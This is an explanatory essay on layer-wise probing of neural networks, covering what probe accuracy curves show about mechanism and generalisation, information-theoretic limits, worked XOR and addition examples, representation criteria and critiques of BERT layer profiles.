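# What layer-wise probing can show about how a neural network computes its answers, and about generalisation beyond its training data

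## What probing measures and the two claims at issue

Layer-wise probing tests what information is present inside a neural network at each stage of its processing. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. For each stage, the researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the network's internal numbers there. The researcher leaves the network itself unchanged and compares the probes' accuracy.

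*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), followed within a few years by studies of translation systems, sentence encoders and image classifiers. Probing is now mainly used on large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for studying the internals of these models.

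Researchers have used probes to support two different claims. One is that the network computes its answer in a particular way (mechanism). The other is that what the network has learned still works on inputs unlike those it learned from (generalisation). There can be good evidence for a mechanism and none for generalisation, although the two claims are easy to conflate.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

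A language model takes in a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the vector at the word "it" can take in information about the noun "it" refers to. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. The values these numbers take for a particular input are called the network's activations.

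Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Write x for the input, f_l(x) for the vector after layer l, and a_k and m_k for what the attention and the MLP of layer k add. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues do, the result is a plain sum:

f_l(x) = f_0(x) + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l)

Here f_0(x) is the vector before the first layer, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, liken it to an addressable memory that attention reads from and writes to. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore be detecting information that layer 3 added, or that came in with the input words, and that no layer has changed since.

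### A probing study, step by step

In Belinkov's notation, the model under study, f, maps an input x to an output. The probe, g, takes the model's activations at layer l, written f_l(x), and predicts the property of interest, z. The researcher trains g on the probing dataset after f has been trained on a different one, the original dataset.

For example, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, holds information about logical validity. Their x is a prompt with some premises, a candidate conclusion and an instruction to answer YES or NO, and their z is whether the conclusion follows. They took 600 valid arguments that follow 30 proof patterns across 20 subject areas, and made an invalid version of each by changing one thing in the conclusion, usually by negating it. This gave them 1,200 prompts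 in total.

They ran every prompt through the model and saved the activations at a fixed token position. For each layer they trained a probe, a logistic regression that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. They trained on the prompts from 29 proof patterns, tested on the thirtieth, and repeated this until every pattern had been used as the test. A probe with that many weights can do well on its training items by memorising them, so only the score on the test items counts.

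The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random valid case above a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score stayed at or below 0.60 through layer 4, rose through the middle of the network and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. Layer-wise probing typically produces a curve like this. Belinkov stresses that every point on it depends on the probe and both datasets as well as the model.

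### Five claims that researchers rest on such a curve

Stated for this example, and running from the weakest to the strongest, the claims are:

1. Validity is decodable at layer 16.
2. The network computed validity, and did not merely carry along something that was already in the input.
3. The layers after layer 16 use validity.
4. The network produces its answer by a stated procedure, for instance by deriving what follows from the premises and comparing the conclusion with it.
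5. That procedure also works on arguments unlike the pretraining data.

The first four concern mechanism and the last concerns generalisation.

The curve is direct evidence for decodability. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that it supports little else. Their example is refusal, where a model turns down a harmful request. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded at a layer, but not that the layer computes it. An inaccurate probe shows even less because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may be too weak to find information that is there.

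Belinkov quotes an early rationale for probing from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018): if a model is "computing certain information, or merely keeping track of it", a researcher should be able to extract that information. Because extraction should succeed in both cases, it cannot show whether the network computed a property or only carried it along. The usual evidence for computation is that the probe's score rises with depth, which Villuri and colleagues call "the signature of a computed judgment, not a surface read". The rise is decent evidence that something happened between layer 4 and layer 16, because a property that was explicit in the words should have been readable from the start. It is weaker evidence about what happened. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, the probe's score fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so a good part of what the probe detects is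 how plausible the conclusion sounds by itself.

The probe may also be doing the computing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that predict the correct answer to a sum, with accuracy rising with depth to more than 90%. They can find the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. The paper then discusses the concern that the activations may also hold the operands, in which case a flexible enough probe could learn to do the arithmetic itself.

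Even if the network computes validity by layer 16, later layers may ignore it. Belinkov points out that the probe g is trained after the network f, and that g's success never depends on what f outputs. Millière and Buckner give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. They take from the philosophy of representation three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature: the pattern carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and it can misrepresent the feature. Standard probing gives evidence only about the first condition. To test the second, researchers need an intervention, an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output.

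Even a successful intervention does not establish which procedure the network uses. Joshi and colleagues accept it as evidence that changing the network at that point changes the output under the tested conditions, but not as evidence that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, so anyone who claims to know a mechanism should be able to state its steps.

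*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses a probe to predict the final answer from the activations at the last token of the question, and takes high accuracy to indicate that "the reasoning is complete at layer l". High accuracy indicates only that the answer can be decoded at layer l. The reasoning may be complete there, but the probe may instead be finishing it, or the model may go on to reach its output by another route.

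The slide is common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They rightly call these potential gaps, because they had to infer the strength of a claim from its verb, and a verb like "encodes" may just be conventional in the field.

The generalisation claim in the list assumes that somebody knows the procedure. A plainer version is that the model's competence holds up on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher can test this without a probe, by giving the model such inputs and marking its answers, and a layer curve cannot replace that test.

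### Behavioural sensitivity and learned abstraction

People also summarise such results by saying that a model "has the concept" of validity, negation or a verb class. This can mean either that the model shows behavioural sensitivity or that it has a learned abstraction. Behavioural sensitivity is a change in the model's output when the property changes in the input, such as a change from YES to NO when an invalid conclusion replaces a valid one. A learned abstraction is an internal variable that stays the same across different surface forms of a concept and that the network reuses in new cases. A long table of memorised questions and answers would show behavioural sensitivity without containing any abstraction.

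*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other. Jian and Manning (2026) had compared the next-word predictions that GPT-2 small, an early language model, made after different verbs over the course of its training. Predictions for verbs like "give" and "sell" diverged from those for verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within each class diverged from one another. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns the abstract classes first.

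Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same criteria to simulated learners that cannot form a class, because they estimate each verb's next-word probabilities only from that verb's own data. One such learner, whose estimates move smoothly from uniform guesses to the true probabilities, still showed the class difference first in 85% of 5,400 runs. This happens because, under these criteria, a class difference counts as soon as distances between classes are reliably larger than distances within them, however small both are, while differences within a class count only once they pass a fixed size.

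So outputs that sort neatly by class do not show that the network contains a class variable. Houghton and Kapatsinski go further and doubt that the distinction is always well defined. In a network that spreads everything it learns over the same weights, what it has learned about "give" may not be separable from what it has learned about verbs of that class. This doubt is fair, and it is a reason to define "abstraction" by things an experimenter can check, such as reuse in new cases.

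A high probe score establishes neither claim. Qwen3-0.6B outputs YES to all 1,200 prompts described above, so its answers do not depend on validity, yet the probe scores 0.96 on validity.

### Three sets of inputs

"Distribution" here means how often each kind of input, with its label, appears in a body of data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, distinguishes the distributions of the pretraining data, the later training data and the test data, and uses "within-distribution" only when two of them do not differ. In probing, the corresponding sets are the model's pretraining data, the probe's training items and the probe's test items, so "within-distribution" has a definite meaning only if the writer names the two being compared.

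The held-out test split causes much confusion. Suppose a researcher shuffles 1,000 labelled sentences, trains the probe on 800 and tests it on the other 200. Shuffling makes the 200 resemble the 800, but it doesn't change the pretraining data, which was already fixed. That data might contain all 1,000 sentences, none of them, or thousands of near-copies but none of the originals. The split would be the same in each case, and the probe's test score might be too.

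Villuri and colleagues used a harder split than this, because their test items follow a proof pattern absent from the probe's training items. This is a distribution shift for the probe, but it may not be one for Qwen3, since the pattern may have appeared many times in its pretraining data.

To settle that, researchers need to know what the pretraining data contained, and often they cannot. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* pointed out in 2022 that the training data of large models is often not public. The review uses the label "assumed shift" for studies that assume their test items are new to the model. Millière and Buckner cite evidence from 2023 that GPT-4 did much worse than reported on Codeforces programming contest problems that were not in its training data.

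### The defence of within-distribution studies

Researchers who test a model only on inputs like its training data can argue that they are studying how it computes its answers, and that how far the ability extends is a separate question.

A mechanism claim can be limited in this way because it is always about some stated set of inputs. How a network computes its answers on the inputs it handles well is worth knowing, even if it does something else on others. How it behaves on unfamiliar inputs is a separate question, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small transformers on synthetic tasks where several different rules all give perfect accuracy on data like the training data but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Different models followed different rules, and accuracy on familiar data could not have revealed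 which rule each model followed.

Their other result makes the separation less clear. They could use attention patterns recorded only on familiar inputs to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when they disabled such patterns, they found that a pattern can suppress the rule it predicts. Internal evidence from familiar inputs can therefore help predict generalisation without explaining it.

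A researcher who gives the defence sets aside only the claim about generalisation. They must still say which inputs the mechanism claim covers, and show that on those inputs the network computes the property, uses it, and reaches its answer by the stated steps. This is hard to show on familiar inputs, because surface features such as wording and length often go along with the property. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, warns of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers check an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. It recommends a controlled shift to new inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the competing shortcuts.

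The new inputs must differ from those the researcher used to build the explanation, but they can be ordinary by the standard of the pretraining data, so this is not the generalisation test that the defence declines. Rival accounts of the mechanism must also predict different outcomes on these inputs. Suppose one researcher thinks that a model derives consequences from premises, and another thinks that it reacts to how plausible the conclusion sounds. They need valid arguments with implausible conclusions and invalid arguments with plausible ones, and logic textbooks contain many of both. Without some such tests, neither researcher knows how the model computes its answer, even on familiar inputs.

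## What follows in theory from a property being readable at a layer

When a probe for validity scores no more than 0.60 at layer 4 and 0.95 at layer 16, both layers almost certainly still hold the same amount of information about validity, in the technical sense of "information". The probe scores higher at layer 16 because that layer holds the information in a form that suits the probe better.

### The data-processing argument

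Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a yes-or-no property z is equally likely to go either way, the uncertainty about it, H(z), is one bit. The mutual information between z and an input x is the amount by which learning x reduces that uncertainty:

I(z; x) = H(z) − H(z | x)

Here H(z | x) is the uncertainty about z that remains for someone who has x.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probing study should estimate this quantity for a network's activations. They then showed that the true value is not very interesting. The activations are a fixed function of the input, so anyone with the input can compute them, and nobody can learn more about z from the activations than from the input itself. This is a case of the data-processing inequality:

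I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

If no two inputs produce the same activations, someone could in principle recover the input from the activations. The activations therefore cannot hold less information than the input either, so both hold the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT, an early language model, holds exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT.

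In 2020 the uniqueness of activations was an assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for standard left-to-right language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last-token activations is a function of the model's weights. This function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of landing in it. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the second case holds, and ordinary training almost surely never moves the weights into the thin set. They also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion, in six models and found no two prompts with identical last-token activations at any layer.

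The result can fail when activations are rounded. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical activations for different inputs in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, it reports a modest number, mostly in deeper layers, and attributes them to the rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. They are right, but this also makes a probe's success less impressive, since the information is present either way. The differences that carry it can be tiny. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the two closest prompts were only 0.001 apart. A difference that small counts in full towards mutual information, but a probe trained on a few hundred examples may learn nothing from it.

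The amount of information can rise between layers in one case, when a probe reads a single token position, as probes usually do. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token holds nothing about the earlier words, and attention has to bring that information in. This happens very early, since the last-token activations already differed for every pair of prompts at layer 1. Later attention may bring the same information in again in a more convenient form, so a rise in probe accuracy between layers 4 and 16 reflects a change in the form of the information, not its amount.

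### What the curve measures instead

Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may improve with depth. They compared BERT's vector for a word, which depends on the sentence, with a fastText vector, which is the same wherever the word appears. In theory, the BERT vector holds at least as much information about the word's part of speech. Yet when they trained deep probes on both kinds of vector in eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse in six. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. Ease of extraction therefore affects the results of even a powerful probe, because the probe measures what it can learn to read from its training examples.

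*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalises this idea. It fixes a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, and defines V-information as the reduction in uncertainty that predictors from V can achieve. Its motivating example is an enemy's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but are of little use to anyone who cannot break the code. Decrypting the messages creates usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

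A rising curve therefore measures how easily one kind of probe can read the property. A different kind of probe may give a different curve for the same network, and both curves would be correct.

To estimate mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. For the same reason, they reject selectivity, a score that favours probes that are bad at memorising arbitrary labels. Their advice suits that goal, but by their own argument the answer is known before the experiment starts. I find simple probes more useful because, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, they can show whether information has a form that later parts of the network could easily use.

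### A worked example: exclusive or

Let a and b be two independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Let z be their exclusive or (a XOR b), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The pair (a, b) determines z, so the input contains one bit of information about z.

The best-fitting logistic regression on (a, b) nevertheless gives both inputs a weight of zero and predicts a probability of 0.5 in all four cases. A linear threshold can get three of the four cases right. For example, the rule "answer 1 if a + b is more than 0.5" is wrong only when both flips are 1.

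No linear threshold rule gets all four cases right. Suppose the rule answers 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. Getting the two cases with z = 1 right requires w₁ + c and w₂ + c to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is positive. Getting the two cases with z = 0 right requires c and w₁ + w₂ + c to be zero or less, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is zero or less, a contradiction.

Now let a layer of the network compute the product ab and add it to the activations.

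| a | b | z = a XOR b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matches z in every row, and it is a weighted sum of a, b and ab. A linear probe's accuracy can therefore rise from chance to 100%, even though the information about z has stayed at one bit. A probe with its own hidden layer could have computed the product ab, so its accuracy would have been 100% from the start.

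The jump shows that the network computed ab, which is the hard part of the problem. But it did not compute z, because the probe did the final sum. Perfect linear decoding of z here shows at most that a later layer could do the same sum just as easily.

A later layer may not use z, even if a probe can read it. Suppose the network's output is simply a, which is independent of z. The probe still scores 100%, just as it would if the output depended on z. Researchers have also used interventions to measure cases of unused information in real networks.

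### Two networks that add

Even if a researcher also shows that the network uses the property, this does not show how the network computed it.

Two hypothetical networks give correct answers to every sum of two digits from 0 to 9. The lookup network stores 100 answers, one for each ordered pair of digits. The adding network has a procedure for adding two quantities. At layer l, both networks hold only the answer, in the same code, which has one vector for each total from 0 to 18. The layers after l are identical in both networks and turn this vector into a written answer.

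Write c(s) for the vector that stands for the total s. On all 100 problems, both networks have

f_l(x) = c(a + b)

A probe at layer l takes only f_l(x) as input, so any probe, simple or complex, gives the same results on both networks. An intervention at layer l replaces f_l(x) with another vector and runs the remaining layers, so it also has the same effect on both. No experiment at layer l on these 100 problems can distinguish the two networks.

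If both networks are given 12 + 5, the lookup network has no stored answer, but the adding network can produce 17 if its earlier layers can supply the quantity 12. It already has a code for 17 because it needs one for 8 + 9. Success on the familiar sums, even with perfect probes and successful interventions at layer l, does not show that a network can answer an unfamiliar one.

The two networks differ in how they reach the answer, and layer l contains only the result, so a researcher could tell them apart on familiar sums by disabling parts of earlier layers. In the lookup network, disabling the part that stores 7 + 8 would spoil that answer and leave 7 + 9 intact. In the other network, damaging the shared adding procedure would probably spoil many answers at once.

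Failure on new inputs can also mislead, because a network may fail despite performing the right computation. Suppose the adding network can output 12 as a total but cannot process it as an input, because it has only been given single digits to add. It will get 12 + 5 wrong, although it does add. Millière and Buckner similarly note that linguists often attribute a speaker's mistakes to limits of memory or attention, rather than concluding that the speaker lacks the grammar. They also warn that explaining failures this way requires independent evidence, because otherwise anyone could protect a theory from any failure.

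If the adding network holds quantities as positions along a scale, a researcher can get such evidence by setting one quantity to 12 directly inside the network, with the other at 5, and checking whether the answer is 17. If it is, the network can add 12 and the fault lies in how it reads the numeral. If it is not, the claim that the network adds holds only for a limited range of quantities, which may still include single digits.

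### How much a result should change someone's mind

A result supports a claim over a rival only if the claim makes that result more likely than the rival does. Let H be the claim, R the rival and E the result. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

The last term is the likelihood ratio. It is the number by which the result multiplies the odds.

In the validity example, H might be that the model computes whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and R that it only represents how plausible the conclusion sounds. E is a high probe score. The figures in this table are illustrative, and the last two columns assume that H and R are the only possibilities and start out equally likely.

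| Design | P(E given H) | P(E given R) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H after a high score | Belief in H after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Control for plausibility | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |
| Control that also makes the task harder | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% | 18% |

The high score is equally likely under H in the first two designs, so the whole difference between 51% and 90% comes from how likely it is under the rival. A control works by lowering that second probability. Here, the researcher might choose arguments so that plausible conclusions are equally common among valid and invalid ones. If the model represents only plausibility, a probe for validity should then score near chance. As the last row shows, a control can be worth having even if it makes the task harder and the high score somewhat less likely under H.

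Repeating the uncontrolled experiment is a poor substitute for running a controlled one. Matching one controlled result would take 42 independent high scores, each with a ratio of 1.06. The scores would not be independent if the same surface feature produced all of them, as it might if researchers ran the same prompts through 42 models.

The figures are often guesses, but researchers can sometimes estimate the rival's figure by building the rival and running it. Houghton and Kapatsinski did this with a simulated learner that could not form verb classes, and it still showed the supposed sign of them in 85% of runs. Even if a learner with real classes always produced that sign, the ratio would be at most 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, which would raise a 50% probability of real classes to 54%. The sign is therefore weak evidence against this rival, though the simulation covers only one rival under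 particular settings.

A control also works only against the rival explanations it targets. Suppose H starts at 50% and two rivals start at 25% each, and that both rivals would produce a high score 90% of the time. If the researcher controls for one rival and brings its figure down to 10%, a high score raises H to about 66%, compared with about 90% if both were controlled for. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the uncontrolled rival. A rival that nobody has thought of has the same effect, but it can't be included in the calculation.

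The two worked examples are extreme cases because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 in both. A perfect probe score for a XOR b is equally likely whether the output uses z or depends on a alone, and every result at layer l is equally likely whether the network adds or looks up the answer. These results should therefore not change anyone's mind about how the network computes its output.

### When activations count as a representation

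When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the layer "represents" the property. Philosophers have examined this inference closely, partly because neuroscientists had been making it about brains.

In a typical brain-decoding study, volunteers look at different pictures in a scanner, and researchers train a linear classifier to identify which picture a person was seeing from the activity in a brain region. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the principle that such decoding is strong evidence about what the activity represents. The best argument for the dictum is that brain regions may process one another's signals through something like a weighted sum. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so it could stand in for the next brain region.

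Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the training cases, whether or not the brain uses it. In one study, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from brain region V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion. Anyone who located motion processing by the highest score would therefore choose the wrong region.

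I would be careful about applying this case to language models, partly because a brain scanner blurs together the activity of many neurons, and some explanations attribute the V1 result to biases in the blurred signal. Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, but a probe trained on them can still pick up differences that the network does not use. The layer with the highest probe score is therefore not necessarily the one where the property matters most.

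Decoding also does not show which code the system uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, and explains that this can work whenever one code maps systematically to the other. A probe that outputs a sum in decimal is therefore poor evidence that the network stores the sum in decimal.

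Ritchie and colleagues want researchers to keep using decoding, but to connect the structure of the activity with behaviour. In some studies, the further a brain response lay from the classifier's boundary between two categories, the faster people categorised the picture. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because people's reaction times depend on how their brains read the signal. Ritchie and colleagues accept that it does not settle what the brain represents.

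Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the question into a set of tests for language models. Millière and Buckner's three conditions come from this paper, where they are called Information, Use and Misrepresentation. Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

A successful probe is enough to satisfy the Information condition, because its error puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the property. But given the data-processing argument, this condition excludes very little. With a powerful enough probe and enough data, almost any layer will meet it for any property that the input determines.

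To test for Use, the researcher changes the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the network's output then gets worse, the network was using the information. The test checks the other properties because damage to them could also make the output worse. Harding imagines a model that has to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "The man with the children". A researcher tries to remove the information about singular and plural, and the model starts to choose badly. The cause could instead be that the change also scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb.

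Harding acknowledges that the recipe is difficult to apply in practice because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property. Researchers have to use probes as stand-ins for those layers, and which probes are good stand-ins is an open problem. If the later layers can read the property in a way that none of the chosen probes can, the researcher may leave that way of reading it intact and wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information.

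Misrepresentation requires that the activations can be wrong about the property. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

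A probe alone can establish only the Information condition. It cannot show use, for the reason given in the XOR example. It also cannot show misrepresentation. If a probe wrongly labels "waltzes" a verb, the mistake could be the probe's, because the activations might encode the word correctly in a form that this probe reads badly. Only the effect on BERT's output can show whether the error is in the probe or in the activations.

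*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions are tied to a task. They can show that a model represents a property for judging grammar, for example, but not that it represents the property in general, so the resulting explanations apply less widely. This limitation matters little for a claim about mechanism, which covers only stated inputs anyway. It is a bigger problem for a claim that the model has learned an abstraction, because a researcher would have to run the tests in new cases to show that the model reuses the same variable there.

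In one of the worked examples, the network holds a, b and ab but outputs only a. Changing ab while holding a and b fixed changes the probe's reading of z but not the output, so z fails the Use condition. The network therefore does not represent z for this task, even though the probe reads z perfectly.

The lookup network and the adding network both meet Harding's conditions for representing the sum at layer l, although only the second computes it by adding. In both networks, the code at layer l carries the sum, and changing the code changes the answer. If either network produced the code for 16 in response to 7 + 8, replacing it with the code for 15 would correct the answer.

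## Accuracy across layers and the baselines for reading it

The best-known layer profile comes from BERT. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight labelling tasks and found that the tasks became readable in roughly the order that older language software followed. That software labelled each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), then worked out the sentence's grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference).

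### The pipeline in BERT

Information about a phrase may be in several layers at once, so Tenney and colleagues gave each probe a weighted mix of layers rather than a single layer. They used two measures to locate each task among the layers.

For the first measure, a probe had access to all 24 layers and the input embeddings (layer 0), and learned a weight s_l for each, with the weights adding up to one. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer the probe draws on:

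centre of gravity = Σ l · s_l

For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer l is Δ_l = Score(l) − Score(l − 1), and the "expected layer" is the average layer weighted by these gains, leaving out layer 0:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reports the same order on both measures: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference. It concludes that BERT represents the steps of the traditional pipeline "in an interpretable and localizable way".

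However, the two measures give different locations for the steps. The largest gains were mostly in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

They also followed single sentences through BERT's layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. Once they had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues, who call the work exploratory, read this as BERT using the semantic role to revise an earlier decision. The role and entity labels may instead have improved separately as more of the context, such as the word "playoffs", reached that position.

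### How well the order holds up

Tenney and colleagues judged the order by looking at the scores, but Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested it statistically. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity's correlation with it was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.319, p = 0.44).

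They also object to the expected layer, because averaging treats layer numbers as quantities when they are only ranks. This is a little harsh, since layer numbers do count processing steps, but an average can mislead. If half of a task's gain came in layer 1 and half in layer 23, the expected layer would be 12, a layer that contributed nothing. This matters here because the gains for the three most semantic tasks were spread over most of the network. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them.

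A task whose gains are spread across many layers will have a later average layer than one whose gains come early, even if both begin in layer 1. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive. The same evidence fits equally well with a network that handles surface form, grammar and meaning in parallel throughout its layers, with meaning spread more evenly across them.

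They found similar problems in another 2019 study of BERT, by Jawahar and colleagues, which had placed surface information in the lower layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and this order was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the surface tasks. Some of the curves were also very flat. For verb tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 percentage points, so the choice of best layer could easily be due to noise.

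Results for other models are mixed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. Within part-of-speech tagging, however, verbs became easier to recognise over many layers, while adjectives and adverbs became harder in the later ones. A single peak for part-of-speech tagging averages over these differences. How a model is trained can also change the profile. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers.

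### Lemma and inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, checked whether such profiles hold for newer models. They probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, in six languages. They predicted each word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (its grammatical form, such as past tense).

Linear probes predicted the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy then declined steadily. It fell from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large, and from 95% to 25% for Turkish. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 90% and 100% at nearly every layer, with Turkish slightly lower. Both patterns appeared in every model, so they are not specific to BERT.

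It is less clear what these accuracy curves show about processing. The word "walked" has its past-tense ending from the start, so a flat curve for inflection is not evidence that any layer computed it. The falling curve for the lemma does not show that the network discards it. Accuracy fell less for probes with a hidden layer, which suggests that part of the decline reflects a change in how the network encodes the information. Li and Subramani say that their probes detect only correlations.

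The decline is not always smooth either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to compare texts by meaning. A word's identity was hardest to read around the middle of the network and somewhat easier later. Scores on several tasks that depend on meaning also dipped in the middle layers. The paper therefore warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

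### Why the best layer may not be where the work happens

A network may compute a property before the layer where a probe reads it most accurately, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward and a later layer may only make them easier to read.

Suppose that layer 3 computes a yes-or-no property and adds +1 or −1 to one number in a token's vector. That number also contains unrelated information, say about the text's topic, which is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that checks whether the number is positive will be right 84% of the time. At layer 9, attention fetches a copy of the topic information from another token and subtracts half of it. The standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the probe's accuracy rises to 98%, its highest at any layer, although layer 9 did nothing with the property.

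The largest gain in this example does come at layer 3, where accuracy rises from 50% to 84%. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, proposed looking at the layer with the largest gain instead of the layer where accuracy peaks. They probed seven BERT models, each for a different language. On average, accuracy for words used with an unusual part of speech peaked at layer 6.1, but the largest gain came at layer 1.3. In the German model, the peak was at layer 11 and the largest gain at layer 1.

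The choice of measure can reverse the order in which two tasks appear across the layers. Accuracy peaked later for unusual parts of speech than for usual ones (layer 6.1 versus 3.6), but the largest gain came earlier (layer 1.3 versus 2.3). The order also varied across the seven models.

Gains in accuracy between layers are not reliable evidence of computation either. Attention first brings in information from other words in the sentence at layer 1, and the probe may improve only because it can use those words. To interpret a high score or a large gain, researchers compare it with baselines, each chosen to test a particular alternative explanation.

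### Majority class and shuffled labels

The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether a probe of GPT-2 could tell if two phrases refer to the same thing, a task called coreference. A logistic regression was right 81.2% of the time, but always giving the most common answer scores 78.3%. Beating this baseline shows that unbalanced labels don't fully explain the probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be using anything in the input. For AUROC the baseline is always 0.5, however unbalanced the labels are.

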